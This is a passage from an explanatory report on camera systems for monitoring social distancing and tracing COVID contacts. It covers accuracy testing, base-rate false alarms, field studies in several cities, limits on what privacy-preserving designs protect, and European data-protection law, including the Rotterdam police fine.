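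The city's pilot came after a scandal over the sharing of biometric data had already damaged public trust, as Biometric Update's *South Korea launching facial recognition CCTV pilot to trace COVID cases* points out. According to Biometric Update's *Rights groups demand halt to South Korea facial recognition surveillance project*, the government had reportedly handed over at least 170 million face photographs in a project to develop face recognition for airport immigration.

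### After January 2022

The system was due to start in January 2022, but there is no known public record of whether it operated, how many patients it traced or how often it was wrong. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 276* describes it as deployed and gives the date as 1 January 2022, but the entry's only source is the Reuters article from the month before, so it is not evidence that anyone used the system.

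Bucheon has continued to invest in cameras and software for other purposes. Asia Business Daily's *'Smart City' Bucheon... Strengthening Safety Network with Intelligent CCTV* reported in 2024 that the city was spending more than 1.7 billion won that year on new and replacement security cameras, as part of a programme that uses AI to choose which video staff should watch. In September 2026, the city and the Korea Internet & Security Agency agreed to build a system of AI agents that will analyse missing people's behaviour and routes and pass the results to police, according to Edaily's *AI 에이전트로 실종자 찾는다…KISA·부천시 맞손* (2026). Searching for missing people resembles contact tracing, but there is no evidence that either project reuses the tracing system.

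### Face recognition for quarantine

Cha cites a March 2021 report from Columbia Law School that lists China, Russia, India, Poland, Japan and several American states among other governments that had introduced face recognition to track COVID-19 patients, or at least experimented with it. That description covers both brief trials and working systems, so the list does not show how many of these governments used face recognition to trace contacts.

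Moscow used facial recognition to monitor people under quarantine, according to The Week's *A city in South Korea will test facial recognition technology*. This differs from contact tracing because the authorities already know who is in quarantine and where they live. The software therefore only has to recognise those people if they go out, without measuring distances or identifying strangers.

The number of wrong matches depends on how widely the authorities search. Suppose they use a camera at the entrance of an apartment building to look only for the three residents in quarantine. With the same error rate of one in 100,000, about 3 in every 100,000 other people who walk past would set off a false alarm. If the authorities used every camera in the city to look for all 10,000 people in quarantine, about one passer-by in ten would falsely match somebody on the list.

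## Testing the whole system where it will be used

Scores for detection, distance and tracking each measure one part of a system, usually on video recorded elsewhere. A buyer needs to know how well the parts work together with the cameras and crowds at their own site, and whether using the system benefits public health. Five tests can help assess this, each harder to run than the one before.

| Test | What the testers compare | What a good result leaves open |
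|---|---|---|
| People found | The software's detections with people marked by hand | Whether it puts them in the right place |
| Position error | Calculated positions with measured ones | Whether it judges pairs near the limit correctly |
| Violations flagged | Alarms with pairs who really were too close | How long they stayed close |
| Contacts recorded | The list of who met whom, and for how long, with an independent record | Whether acting on the list helps anyone |
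| Effect | Behaviour or infections with and without the system | Whether another site would see the same effect |

Good results on the early tests don't guarantee good results on the later ones. Software could find every shopper in a supermarket and locate each one to within 10 centimetres, but it won't reduce close contact if the shoppers ignore the loudspeaker.

### Twelve videos and a score of 93%

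Al-Sa'd, Kiranyaz and colleagues (2022), in *A Social Distance Estimation and Crowd Monitoring System for Surveillance Cameras*, ran versions of the first three tests on one system. Their software finds people's joints instead of drawing boxes around them, and takes the midpoint between the feet as a person's position. If the feet are hidden, it estimates the position from the torso. It then smooths each person's path and fills in short gaps.

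The researchers used 12 videos from three public collections. Four show six people walking around a room, seven show about 20 people outside a Swiss university building, and one is the Oxford street video. They repeated the scoring for every distance limit from 1 to 2.5 metres, in steps of 5 centimetres, and averaged the results.

For each frame, they checked whether the software correctly reported that at least one pair was too close. It was right in 93.3% of frames, and its F1 score was 93.6%:

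F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. With a precision of 100% and a recall of 10%, F1 is only 18%, although the ordinary average of the two is 55%.

Another score compares the number of violations in each frame with the number the software reports. It divides the difference by the true number plus one, then subtracts the result from 1. If ten pairs are too close and the software reports six, the frame scores 1 − 4 ÷ 11, or 64%. The system averaged 77.0% on this measure.

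Counting the violations in a frame is much harder than judging whether there are any. Twenty people form 190 pairs, and the software only has to flag one of them to get a busy frame right. On one outdoor camera, a simpler comparison method scored 39.9% for the number of people and 20.9% for the number of violations, but still judged 82.7% of the frames correctly.

A system can also score well on busy scenes without detecting violations reliably. The accuracy, precision and recall that Al-Sa'd and colleagues report for the Oxford street imply that about 94% of the frames contained a violation of the 2-metre limit. Software that raised an alarm in every frame would therefore have had an accuracy of about 94% and an F1 score of about 97%. The real system had an accuracy of 98.3% and an F1 score of 99.1%. On three of the outdoor cameras, practically every frame contained a violation, so those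 videos could reveal hardly any false alarms.

The researchers also compare their Oxford results with the 92.8% accuracy Yang and colleagues reported for their own system. But those older figures imply that only about 83% of frames contained a violation, so the two teams can't have scored their systems against the same correct answers, and some of the improvement may come from an easier test.

For each video, the researchers used a program to find the smoothing and tracking settings that gave the smallest position error on that same video. This required knowing where everyone really was, which nobody would know at a new site. The best settings varied widely even between cameras in the same room, so they may not work well elsewhere.

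This probably didn't inflate the main result much, since the system still got 91.8% of frames right without smoothing or tracking. It may matter more on difficult cameras. On the outdoor camera where the simpler method did badly, smoothing and tracking raised the score for people found from 43.5% to 82.9%, and settings chosen in advance might not have raised it as much.

The test also left some people out. The researchers dropped 15% of the Oxford annotations (6,403 of 42,721) because they lay outside the selected area of floor. An operator may reasonably monitor only part of a picture, but the score then applies only to that part. The researchers also sensibly excluded five babies in prams, because a baby and the adult pushing the pram would count as a violation in every frame. An installed system would need its own way to ignore prams.

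The scores leave out two other sources of trouble. The videos came with ready-made ground-plane mappings, so an installer's calibration mistakes could not affect the results. The reported speed of 33.6 frames a second excludes the time needed to find people's joints, and it fell below 12 when more than 17 people were in view. Al-Sa'd and colleagues disclose all of this, and a vendor should be able to disclose the same about its own system.

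### When half the alarms are false

In most public places, only a small share of pairs of people are too close at any moment. Suppose the share is 5%, and the system is right 95% of the time both for pairs who are too close and for pairs who are not. Of 2,000 pairs, 100 are too close, and the system flags 95 of them. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other 1,900, which is another 95, so half of its alarms are false.

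| Pairs truly too close | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19 | 99 | 16% |
| 5% | 95 | 95 | 50% |
| 20% | 380 | 80 | 83% |
| 50% | 950 | 50 | 95% |

The software is equally good in every row. A vendor who tested it on a video in which half the pairs were close could truthfully say that 95% of its alarms were correct, but a buyer who used it in a quiet square would find that half the alarms were wrong. For nine out of ten alarms to be correct when 5% of pairs are too close, the system could wrongly flag at most 10 of the 1,900 pairs that are far enough apart.

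Real error rates also depend on the distance between people. Software will rarely mistake people at opposite ends of a square for a close pair, but it could easily misjudge two people who are 2.1 metres apart. Including many distant pairs in a test therefore raises the measured accuracy without improving the system. A buyer could ask for separate results for pairs within half a metre of the limit.

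False alarms do less damage to statistics if somebody has measured the error rates at the site. In the example, the system flags 9.5% of pairs. Subtracting the 5% false-alarm rate and dividing by 0.90, the difference between the rates at which the system flags real contacts and other pairs, gives the true share of 5%. This corrects the total but doesn't show which alarms were false, so it doesn't help somebody who has been told to quarantine.

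### Trends on real streets

The London project tracked trends and did not warn anyone. Walsh and colleagues tested their detector on images from the city's traffic cameras, where its mean average precision was 46.5%, compared with 64.6% on COCO and 80.3% on a public collection of traffic pictures. It found 57% of the labelled objects in the London images. Those labels covered 7,867 cars, four other kinds of vehicle and only 1,233 people, so the overall figures are weak evidence of how well the detector finds pedestrians.

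To check positions, the team held back one landmark per camera, such as a traffic light, and calculated its position. The mean error was 83 centimetres. They could not check the distances between people, because nobody had measured any in this footage.

The reported average distances rose by only 4 to 20 centimetres after the pavement widenings. Averaging over many people can reveal a change that small if the measurement errors stay the same, but widening a pavement moves people to a different part of the picture, where the errors may differ.

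Keeping the cameras usable took a lot of work. Wind turned them, and leaves grew in front of them. Over 18 months the system made 23.8 billion detections of people and vehicles, and the team rejected about 40% of them because the camera was badly placed or its view was changing too much.

Liebst, Bernasco and colleagues (2025), in *Association Between Social Distancing Compliance and Public Place Crowding*, analysed 56,429 still images from 49 police-supplied camera feeds in Amsterdam, recorded between March 2020 and June 2021. They checked the software against trained coders, who judged distances in some of the images with the help of objects such as paving tiles. The coders' counts of distancing violations agreed well with the software's, scoring above 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement. This tested the software on real local footage, although the coders were also estimating distances.

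Of the 539,127 people in the images, 44% were within 1.5 metres of someone else. The number of people in view explained 80% of the variation in the number of violations of the 1.5-metre rule, so Liebst and colleagues conclude that a headcount is a good enough substitute for measuring distances. Some of this relationship is inevitable, since everyone who breaks the rule is also part of the headcount. But a city that only wants to know where crowding is worst may not need to calibrate its cameras. It would still need distances to find out whether people in equally large crowds had become more careful.

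The team also found that people stood closer together than chance would predict. With 30 people in view, each had about a 60% chance of being too close to someone. If they had been scattered at random over the 650 square metres that an average camera covered, the chance would have been about 27%. Couples and families probably account for part of the difference.

Liebst and colleagues argue that Amsterdam's streets already had enough room and that cities should manage crowds instead of adding space. This is hard to reconcile with the London team's view that wider pavements worked. Neither study shows which view is right, because the London study had no comparison streets and the Amsterdam study did not test any changes to streets.

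In New York, the transport research centre C2SMART also tracked trends with traffic cameras. Its software estimated distances by assuming that everyone was 1.70 metres tall, according to *An Interactive Data Visualization and Analytics Tool* (2020). *NYC Recovery at a Glance* (2020) reports that 82% of pedestrians at 11 locations kept 6 feet apart in late June 2020. *Toward the "New Normal"* (2020) reports that the figure was still about 82% in July, although pedestrian density had risen by 10%. People may have become slightly more careful, or the method may have been too coarse to detect a small change.

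The drone trial in *Innovation in public health surveillance for social distancing during the COVID-19 pandemic* took place on a street in Dhaka, Bangladesh. In clips averaging 30 seconds, the software found about 85% of the people and counted violations with about 82% accuracy. It marked violations on the operator's screen but did not warn the people below.

The system judged how far away people were by assuming everyone was 41 centimetres wide. A person 10 metres away who turned sideways and looked 25 centimetres wide would appear to be 16 metres away. The researchers calibrated the camera with two people standing a metre apart, but they acknowledge they lacked true measurements for the street footage. The 82% is therefore weak evidence that the distances were right.

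### Checking a list of contacts

A system can measure a trend in distancing even if it makes too many mistakes about individuals to produce a reliable list of contacts. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *B-SDA*, filmed a New York crossing from so high up that pedestrians were too small to recognise. They report that 15.6% of people broke the 6-foot rule during the pandemic, compared with 31.4% in June and July 2019. Both figures exclude violations shorter than a second. They attribute the fall to people being careful, but acknowledge that emptier streets also made it easier to keep apart.

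The software followed each person for an average of 5.6 seconds, but people in a hand-checked sample were in view for 19.1 seconds, so it was recording one pedestrian as three or four different people. Over 75% of the recorded violations lasted less than 4 seconds, but some of these could be parts of longer ones.

Broken tracks also inflate the number of pedestrians, and Yang, Sun and colleagues give a formula to correct for this. As printed, it multiplies the number of tracks by 19.1 ÷ 5.6, which more than triples the total instead of reducing it. This may be a misprint, but if they used the formula as printed, their pedestrian totals are far too high and any percentage based on them is wrong.

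Pouw, Toschi and colleagues (2020) took much better measurements at Utrecht's main railway station. In *Monitoring physical distancing for crowd management*, they used 19 overhead 3D sensors on one platform to locate people to within about 5 to 10 centimetres. In a snapshot from May 2020, 3 of 75 passengers were too close to a stranger. In a snapshot with the same number of people a year earlier, about a third were within 1.5 metres of somebody. But the earlier figure seems to include people travelling together, and one snapshot was taken on a Sunday and the other on a Monday.

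To separate companions from strangers, the software treated two people as a group if they spent at least 90% of their time on the platform within 1.5 metres of each other and at least 40% within 1 metre. Pouw and colleagues do not report checking these groupings against who was really travelling together. The software would count two strangers as a group if they arrived at the same moment and shared a bench until the train came. A contact tracer would then lose some of the longest contacts between strangers, which are the ones an interview is most likely to miss.

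The Utrecht data were more useful to the station's managers. The average time passengers spent close to strangers, adjusted for a new timetable, rose 3.5-fold in nine weeks, faster than passenger numbers. More frequent trains reduced this time temporarily. The software also labelled one passenger a repeat offender for coming too close to 28 people, but much of this happened while the passenger waited beside an escalator. The researchers suggest closing that spot to waiting passengers.

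Testing a contact list properly requires a second record that doesn't depend on the cameras. An experiment at an Amsterdam art fair in August 2020 collected one. Cameras captured the movements of 839 visitors (Tanis, Leach and colleagues, 2021, *Smart Distance Lab's art fair, experimental data on social distancing*). The visitors also wore sensors that logged, every second, which other sensors were within 1.5 metres (*Quantifying agent impacts on contact sequences in social interactions*).

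A vendor could give similar sensors to 50 volunteers for an afternoon and compare the contacts the sensors record with those the cameras list. The buyer would want to know how many of the 15-minute contacts the cameras found, how many of the contacts they listed were real, and how far off the durations were. The sensors will also miss some contacts, because they need a clear line between two people.

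### Do warnings make people move apart?

Amsterdam's 1.5-metre monitor was built to warn people. The University of Amsterdam describes it as a digital mirror, a screen that covered each person's face with a green, orange or red smiley depending on how close they were to others. The city first tried it at the entrance to the public library, then planned to take a 3 by 5 metre screen to Dam Square and other busy places on Black Friday. The monitor stored nothing and could not tell which people lived together.

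Its developer, Maarten Sukel, said that children tested it enthusiastically and that it got their parents talking about distancing. Starting such conversations is a reasonable aim for a public campaign, but the university's account doesn't include any measurement of whether people stood further apart.

The art fair provides better evidence about warnings, although they came from a buzzer that visitors wore, not from a camera. On one day, the buzzer went off two seconds after someone came too close, and nobody had explained how it worked. According to *Promoting physical distancing during COVID-19*, visitors with buzzers had a median of 10 contacts, compared with 7 for visitors without them. The organisers then added a short demonstration and removed the delay. After that, visitors with buzzers had a median of 4 contacts, compared with 8 for those without.

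The first version of the device was useless or slightly harmful, but a later version apparently halved the number of contacts. A camera system that takes a few seconds to confirm a violation may have the same problem as the first version. Its warnings are also less precise, because everyone in range of a loudspeaker hears them. Testing the warning is therefore as important as testing the software behind it.

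### From fewer contacts to fewer infections

Even a warning that moves people apart may not prevent many infections. Liebst and colleagues stress that most of the encounters they recorded were brief, outdoors and without conversation, so the risk was fairly low. They didn't measure infections, and neither did the teams in London, Utrecht and Dhaka or Yang and Sun's team in New York, so their results can't show that camera monitoring reduced the spread of the virus.

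Phone apps have stronger evidence at this step because Ferretti and colleagues showed that the NHS app's risk scores predicted later positive tests. To estimate how many cases the warnings prevented, researchers also have to estimate what would have happened without the app. A similar claim for cameras would need both kinds of evidence.

A trial of live warnings could take place in warehouses. Every site would have cameras, but only half, chosen at random, would switch on the screens. The researchers would measure contacts with wearable sensors, so that the measurements didn't depend on the system being tested. They would also regularly test all staff for the virus, whether or not they felt ill. Genetic sequencing would help to separate infections caught at work from those caught at home.

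The trial would have to be large. Suppose 2% of staff would normally catch the virus at work within three months, and the screens prevent a quarter of those infections. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 11,000 people in each group if infections were independent. Because infections come in outbreaks, the number needed could easily double, to about 110 warehouses of 200 staff in each group.

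Measuring only behaviour takes far fewer people. *Practical behavioural solutions to COVID-19* describes an experiment in one supermarket that varied its measures over seven days and recorded customers' distances with wearable sensors. *Nudging physical distancing behaviors during the pandemic* (Shiraly, Khoshdel and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment in the subway stations of Shiraz, Iran, run partly because most earlier evidence relied on what people said they did or intended to do.

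For contact tracing, researchers could randomise patients instead of buildings. Tracers would interview every patient and, for a random half, also search the camera footage. The health department would offer tests to every contact in both groups, then compare how many infected people it found per 100 patients, how quickly it reached them, and how many people it contacted by mistake. If the interviews already found nearly all the infected contacts, most of them at home, the camera search would mainly add people contacted by mistake.

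## Limiting what the cameras record

Testing a system requires recorded video, but the system may be able to run without it. An operator can limit what the sensor captures, what data leaves the camera and how long that data is kept. Vendors and researchers describe many such designs as "privacy-preserving", from those that blur faces to those that send no pictures.

| Design | What it removes | What it leaves |
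|---|---|---|
| Processing in the camera, sending only numbers | Video on networks and servers | A working camera that new software could change |
| Stick figures instead of images | Faces, clothes, surroundings | Body proportions, posture, way of walking |
| Blurred faces | Most facial detail | Clothes, build, way of walking, companions |
| Overhead depth or thermal sensors | Colours and most facial detail | Body shape and movement |
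| Cameras high above the street | Recognisable faces | Paths, times and companions |
| Hourly totals | Records of individuals | Small counts that may point to someone |
| Immediate deletion | Later searches of the video | Everything the system does live |

### Keeping only counts

Yang and colleagues' warning system stores only totals, and they designed it to run without a human supervisor watching the video. They also published the code, so outsiders can check what it does.

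The system first needs counts of people and of violations of the 2-metre rule at many moments, to work out how crowded a place can get before people start to break the rule. Yang and colleagues took these counts from existing public videos, but an operator could collect them without saving any images. Once the limit is set, a headcount is enough to control entry. However, their limit for the Oxford street is only about 9 people per 1,000 square metres, so a shopping street that applied it would have to turn most people away.

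Cristani and colleagues propose cameras that analyse video internally and send only distance estimates to the control room, so anyone who broke into the control room's computers would find no video. But the cameras still capture video, and whoever controls their software could make them send it. A buyer should ask who can install updates and whether anyone outside the operator's organisation would notice a change.

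Even totals can identify people when the numbers are small. If a warehouse log shows one violation between 2 and 3 a.m., and only two people were working, their manager knows who was involved. Reporting daily totals or leaving out small counts would reduce this problem.

Deleting video immediately prevents anyone from searching it later. But then an employee who disputes an alarm has no evidence, and the operator can't measure how many alarms are false. Operators therefore have a reason to keep at least some images.

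### What Amsterdam's Public Eye kept

From 2019 to 2021, Amsterdam counted people in busy places with a system called Public Eye, which the city describes in the Algorithm Register's *Public Eye* entry. Cameras sent encrypted video to a city server, where software counted the people and then deleted the video. Staff saw only the counts. Around the football stadium, the cameras ran only from two hours before an event until it ended.

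The city kept some images to train the software for each location, and a few employees could view them to check the software's accuracy. The entry lists about 300 images per location, but its list of training data includes about 300 for each of four cameras around the stadium and about 1,000 for Dam Square.

The city also argues that a leak would be fairly low risk because the cameras hung too high for people to be easily recognised. But at the Marineterrein, a former naval site, they hung at heights of 3 to 15 metres. If the camera in the earlier distance examples were 3 metres up, the face of someone 4 metres away would be about 35 pixels wide, more than twice as wide as in the 10-metre example. A buyer who hears that a system deletes its video should also ask how many training images there are, who can see them and when the operator will delete them.

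Public Eye also shows how a camera can acquire new uses. It ran on existing city cameras, and the city adapted it during the pandemic to measure distances, according to ITU's *Why the City of Amsterdam developed its own crowd monitoring technology*. At an outdoor gym in the Marineterrein, a strip of lights turned blue when people were too close together and red when there were too many people. The city also used the system to check that people left the area on time during a curfew. The city's project manager, Boen Groothoff, said the aim was to prevent crowding, not to fine people. Still, a passer-by could not have told by looking at a camera whether it was counting people, measuring distances or checking a curfew.

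A cover over the lens is easier to check. Amsterdam tried three prototype cameras with shutters. One opened and closed on a schedule, residents could temporarily close another, and somebody had to wind the third by hand once a week. In December 2021, the city also began requiring owners to report sensors in public places (Wray, 2021, *Amsterdam introduces mandatory register for sensors*). An online map shows who owns each reported sensor and whether it processes personal data. Police cameras are exempt, so people can't use the map to check them.

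The city wanted to move the counting into the cameras so that no video would have to leave them, but the register lists this only as a goal.

### Recognising a stick figure

Bertoni and colleagues suggest that a camera could reduce each person to a pose, a stick figure of joint positions, and send only that to the software that estimates distances. They write that these poses "do not contain any sensitive data", but more recent research shows that poses can be used to identify people.

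In *MIRAGE*, Carr, Che and colleagues (2026) trained software to identify 40 people from labelled recordings made with a depth sensor that tracks 25 joints. When tested on recordings of them from a different camera angle, the software identified the right person in 75.4% of clips, compared with 2.5% for guessing.

Carr and colleagues then built software that disguises people by shifting their joints slightly in every frame. The original recognition software was right only about 10% of the time on the disguised poses. After they retrained it on disguised poses, it was right 43.4% of the time, and the most successful attack reached 49.3%. A vendor who tested only the original software would greatly overstate the protection. Carr and colleagues acknowledge that "privacy-preserving" in their title describes a goal and doesn't guarantee privacy.

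The disguise also protected some people less than others. In the tests with software not trained on disguised poses, the typical person was recognised in about 2% of clips or fewer, but one program recognised one person in 44% of their clips. The disguise moved joints by an average of 21 centimetres, which could make a distance monitor less accurate.

These tests assume that the attacker already has labelled recordings of everyone. An attacker is unlikely to have them for strangers on a street, but an employer with 40 staff could easily make them.

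Larger tests give mixed results. *DPAGait*, a 2026 paper on recognising people by their walk, compares methods on two collections recorded outside the laboratory.

*DPAGait* (2026) reports that the best method using only stick figures put the right person first in 77.4% of searches on GREW, a dataset of 26,000 people. It did so in only 38.1% of searches on Gait3D, which shows 4,000 people filmed by 39 surveillance cameras.

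Replacing people with solid silhouettes can reveal more than replacing them with stick figures. One silhouette method scored 77.7% on GREW and 74.4% on Gait3D. But attackers do much worse without recordings from the same setting. The paper's own method, which combines silhouettes with poses, scored 81.6% on Gait3D when trained on that collection, but only 26% to 29% when trained on others.

Blurring someone's face doesn't hide their outline, walk or clothes. Bucheon's planned mosaic would have left these features visible, and the city's software could use them to track people without face recognition.

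### Depth sensors and high cameras

A depth sensor records how far away each point is instead of its colour. Mounted overhead, it captures mainly people's heads and shoulders. *High-statistics modeling of complex pedestrian avoidance scenarios* (2019) describes images from such sensors at Eindhoven station in the Netherlands as containing "no features allowing individual recognition".

*ICPR 2026 Competition on Privacy-Preserving Person Re-Identification from Top-View RGB-Depth Camera (TVRID)* (2026) describes a contest to match people between four overhead cameras, in one task from depth images alone. The software has to rely on body shape, posture and movement. *IIT Patna at "ICPR 2026 TVRID Competition on Privacy-Preserving Person Re-Identification"* (2026) reports that each person is in view for only 2 to 3 seconds and that two entries achieved strong results.

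*Privacy-Preserving Person Re-Identification from Temporal Sequences with Transformer and Hungarian Optimization* (2026) uses overhead depth images to match people who enter an area with people who leave it, and recommends the method for places such as transport hubs. The method is called privacy-preserving because the images don't show faces, but its purpose is to recognise the same person again. Matching somebody within one visit is easier than recognising them weeks later, and neither gives their name, but a buyer can no longer assume that depth images are anonymous.

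Thermal cameras hide the colours of clothes and most facial detail, but they still show people's outlines and movements. The results for silhouettes are therefore a reason to be cautious about thermal cameras too.

Yang, Sun and colleagues limited detail by filming from farther away rather than using a different sensor. They argue that street-level cameras violate pedestrians' privacy because faces and licence plates can be recognised in the footage. In the video from their high camera in New York, a pedestrian could be smaller than 30 by 30 pixels.

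The camera's height made people harder to detect as well as harder to recognise. The software found 73% of pedestrians and scored only 47.6% on MOTA, a measure of tracking accuracy. A high camera also covers a larger area, so it records more people. The team kept 458 recordings from the pandemic. Anyone who knew when a particular person left a nearby building could look for that person in the recordings and see who they walked with.

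### Paths without pictures

The sensors at Utrecht station send out people's paths instead of images, and Pouw and colleagues condensed those paths further. For each pair of passengers who came within 2.5 metres of each other, their software added up the time spent in each of five distance ranges. It also kept each passenger's time on the platform and the points where they entered and left, but not their position at every moment. The software started a new record after each train departed, so it did not link a passenger's visits on different days.

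Other projects keep the full paths. *Avalanches of choice* (2025) analyses about 30 million paths that 22 overhead sensors recorded at Eindhoven station over three years, and describes the paths as "fully anonymized". Researchers could select passengers by their train and the door they used. A colleague who knew that you took the 8:14 and got off by the second door might be able to pick out your path and see where you waited and who stood beside you.

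Identifying someone from a record of their movements can take little outside knowledge. The research on phone data that Cristani and colleagues cite found that four places and times could be enough to single out a phone user, and that a few such points identified 90% of people in a database of 1 million credit card users. Those databases linked each person's movements over a long period. A system that gives passengers a new number on every visit reveals much less, unless somebody connects the visits by passengers' body shape or walk.

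### Fewer false alarms, more personal inferences

Reducing false alarms can make a system more intrusive. The software needs only two people's positions to measure the distance between them, but to decide whether they are allowed to stand that close, it may also have to infer whether they are related, how old they are or whether they are talking.

Yang, Sun and colleagues' system compares people's paths to identify groups, assumes that the members of each group live together, and exempts these groups as "safe". It recognised pairs within the same group well, but human annotators had decided who belonged together by watching the video, and nobody checked who shared a home. Yang and colleagues' no-record system makes no such inferences and treats a family like any other group.

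At Utrecht, the software classified 15% to 20% of passengers as members of family groups. To exempt them, it had to analyse how long every passenger stayed close to others, including the large majority who were travelling alone.

Cristani and colleagues acknowledge that kinship is sensitive information and propose keeping it inside the camera. This limits who can see the information, but the software still infers who is related. They also suggest that analysing the distances people keep could help detect depression, insecure attachment in children and unconscious bias. Distances recorded over time for a known person can therefore be sensitive even without a picture.

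Some uses can work without identifying families. A general reminder over a loudspeaker does little harm if a family hears it. A city that compares one month with another can leave families in the count if their share of the crowd stays about the same. In a warehouse, few workers are likely to live together, so the software may not need to look for families.

### Why anonymous data can't warn a contact

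Suppose a café customer tests positive on Friday, and tracers want to know who sat near them on Monday. A system that keeps only totals might show 14 violations at lunchtime, but not whether the customer was involved in any. A record like the one from Utrecht could show that passenger 412 spent 11 minutes near passenger 430, but a health department couldn't call either of them.

The record must also still exist four days later, so a system that deletes everything at once can't help.

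A more limited design would lock the recordings for a fixed number of days and release only footage from the times and places a patient mentioned. This would reduce unnecessary searches, but the operator would still store video of everyone during that time.

The table shows the minimum data each use needs while the system is running. Checking its accuracy may require a separate sample of video.

| Use | Least data needed | Identity needed | How long to keep it |
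|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics | Counts of people and, if required, distance violations, with small numbers left out | None | Totals for as long as planners need them; no video |
| Live warnings | Current positions, plus short tracks if the system ignores brief encounters | None | Seconds, or the length of the encounter |
| Contact tracing | Who was near the patient, where and for how long | The patient's, and a way to reach each contact | Days, until tracers have found the contacts |

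## Checking whether the law allows it

A camera system may need a legal basis and an impact assessment even if it names nobody and deletes its video within seconds. Its operator may also have to handle objections. In the European Union, most of these requirements come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The EU's AI Act adds rules for some systems, and national law often determines whether an authority may use the cameras.

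### Whether the data are personal

The GDPR covers any information about an identified or identifiable person. A video of a woman at a crossing is personal data if somebody could reasonably work out who she is, even if the operator doesn't care who she is. Capturing and analysing the video both count as processing, no matter how soon the operator deletes it.

In its *Délibération n° 2020-136 du 17 décembre 2020* (2020), France's data protection regulator, CNIL, applied the GDPR to software that measured how many public transport passengers wore masks. It did so even though it accepted that the software could not identify anyone and that operators would delete the images almost at once. The GDPR would probably also apply to a camera that counts distance violations, even if the video never leaves the camera.

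Fast deletion also makes some rights impossible to exercise. CNIL noted that passengers couldn't ask to see, correct or erase their images, because the images would already be gone.

The totals may fall outside the GDPR once nobody can link them to a person, so an assessor has to check each stage separately. An hourly count may be anonymous even though the video it came from was not, and stick figures or depth images may still be personal data if software can match them to somebody.

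### Finding a legal basis

Before considering the GDPR, Dutch authorities should ask which law gives them the task and the power to switch on the camera, according to Flight (2026) in *Cameras cameras en nog meer cameras*, a lecture on camera surveillance. The GDPR governs how an authority handles data it has lawfully collected, but doesn't give it the power to collect them. Few Dutch laws mention cameras explicitly. Flight lists the customs and prison laws and Article 151c of the Municipalities Act, which deals with cameras and public order. None of these was written for measuring infection risk, so a buyer should ask a city for the exact article it relies on.

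The operator then needs one of the legal bases in the GDPR. Consent is the best known, but it rarely works in a public street. People have to give it freely, knowing what they are agreeing to, and must be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it. A commuter doesn't consent by walking past a sign, and the choice isn't very free if the only route without cameras takes ten minutes longer.

Consent is also a weak legal basis at work, because employees may fear what happens if they refuse. A European employer that followed LandingAI's advice to obtain informed consent would therefore get little legal protection from it.

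Public authorities usually rely on a task in the public interest, which must be laid down in EU or national law. The GDPR's introductory text gives monitoring epidemics as an example of processing that can serve the public interest, but an authority still needs a law that sets out the task. A supermarket or warehouse can rely on its legitimate interests if the monitoring is necessary and the interests of the people on camera don't outweigh them. A system that works well can still fail the necessity test. If a headcount would do, as the Amsterdam street study concluded, an operator would struggle to justify measuring the distance between individuals.

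A separate EU directive applies when the police process data to detect or prosecute crimes, and the Netherlands implements it through its Police Data Act. The same camera can fall under either set of rules, depending on its purpose. Lawyers writing in La Gazette (2021), a French publication, thought that counting masks on public transport mainly served statistical purposes and was closer to managing passenger flows than to detecting offences. They added that such a system could soon change. If an operator began using the images to issue fines, an assessor would have to redo the assessment.

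### Faces and test results

The GDPR prohibits processing health data, or biometric data used to identify someone, unless a listed exception applies. Video of a face becomes biometric data only when software converts the face into measurements that can identify the person.

Once a tracer links the distance between two strangers to a positive test, the record contains health data about the patient, and arguably about the other person too. The distance alone reveals nothing about their health. Contact tracing always makes this link, so it always involves the stricter rules, with or without face recognition.

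One exception covers public health, including serious cross-border threats such as epidemics. It requires an EU or national law with suitable safeguards, so a health department can't rely on it just because there is an epidemic.

Explicit consent is another exception, and Bucheon planned to ask its patients for it. But software that searches a recording for a patient's face also has to process the faces of the other people in it, who haven't consented. A European city that wanted to copy the plan would probably need a law specifically allowing it.

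### Rotterdam's camera cars

Under the GDPR, an operator must complete an impact assessment before starting any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. Large-scale, systematic monitoring of public places always requires one. In the assessment, the operator describes the system, explains why it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks and how it will reduce them. If the remaining risk is high, the operator must consult the regulator before starting.

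The Rotterdam police skipped this step. From 10 April 2020, they used 360-degree cameras mounted on cars to help enforce the city's emergency coronavirus rules, which included keeping 1.5 metres apart. The Dutch data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, contacted the city four days later, according to *Publicatie AP-rapport camera-auto's* (Aboutaleb, 2022), a letter from the mayor to the city council.

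The cars were in use for about five weeks between April and June. DutchNews' *Police fined for filming passersby to check on social distancing* (2022) reports that they took and stored detailed photographs of people in the street, and that the cameras could record faces from a considerable distance, even when the car was moving at up to 50 kilometres an hour. The police stopped using the cars when the regulator asked for information. The regulator opened an investigation after reports that the police had started again.

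The investigation took much longer than the project. In October 2021, the regulator asked the police to let it publish its report sooner by skipping the usual formal response. The police chief discussed this with the mayor and the public prosecutor, who together oversee local policing, and they preferred the normal procedure, knowing it might delay the report until after the municipal elections of March 2022. The newspaper NRC later reported that the mayor, Aboutaleb, had blocked publication. He denied this and said the three had wanted the police to be able to respond because the cars were a new kind of surveillance.

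In December 2022, the regulator fined the police €50,000 for using the cars without first assessing the privacy risks. It also said they had taken far more photographs than strictly necessary. Board member Katja Mur said that with such advanced surveillance "the risks have to be mapped out in advance".

The duty almost certainly came from the Police Data Act rather than the GDPR. The city and police had used the cars under Article 3 of the Police Act, which describes the general task of the police, and the police were responsible for the data. KPMG's *Privacy assurance-rapport inzake Wet politiegegevens (Wpg)* (2023), an audit of the national police under the Police Data Act, covers impact assessments. The Rotterdam region's new camera policy, published in Gemeenteblad (2023) a few months after the fine, also makes the police responsible for the assessment when they use cameras under Article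 3.

In an assessment, the police would have had to explain why the cameras needed to store faces and keep recording while the cars drove between places, and either problem would have been easy to fix in advance. The fine doesn't establish that the cars would have been lawful with an assessment, or that they would have been unlawful in every form.

The GDPR imposes the same kind of duty on companies. In *Besluit boete ICS* (2023), the regulator Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens fined a credit card company €150,000 for failing to carry out an impact assessment. A vendor's assurance that its product is "GDPR-compliant" therefore can't replace the operator's own assessment, which has to cover the actual site and purpose.

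### Masks on the Paris metro

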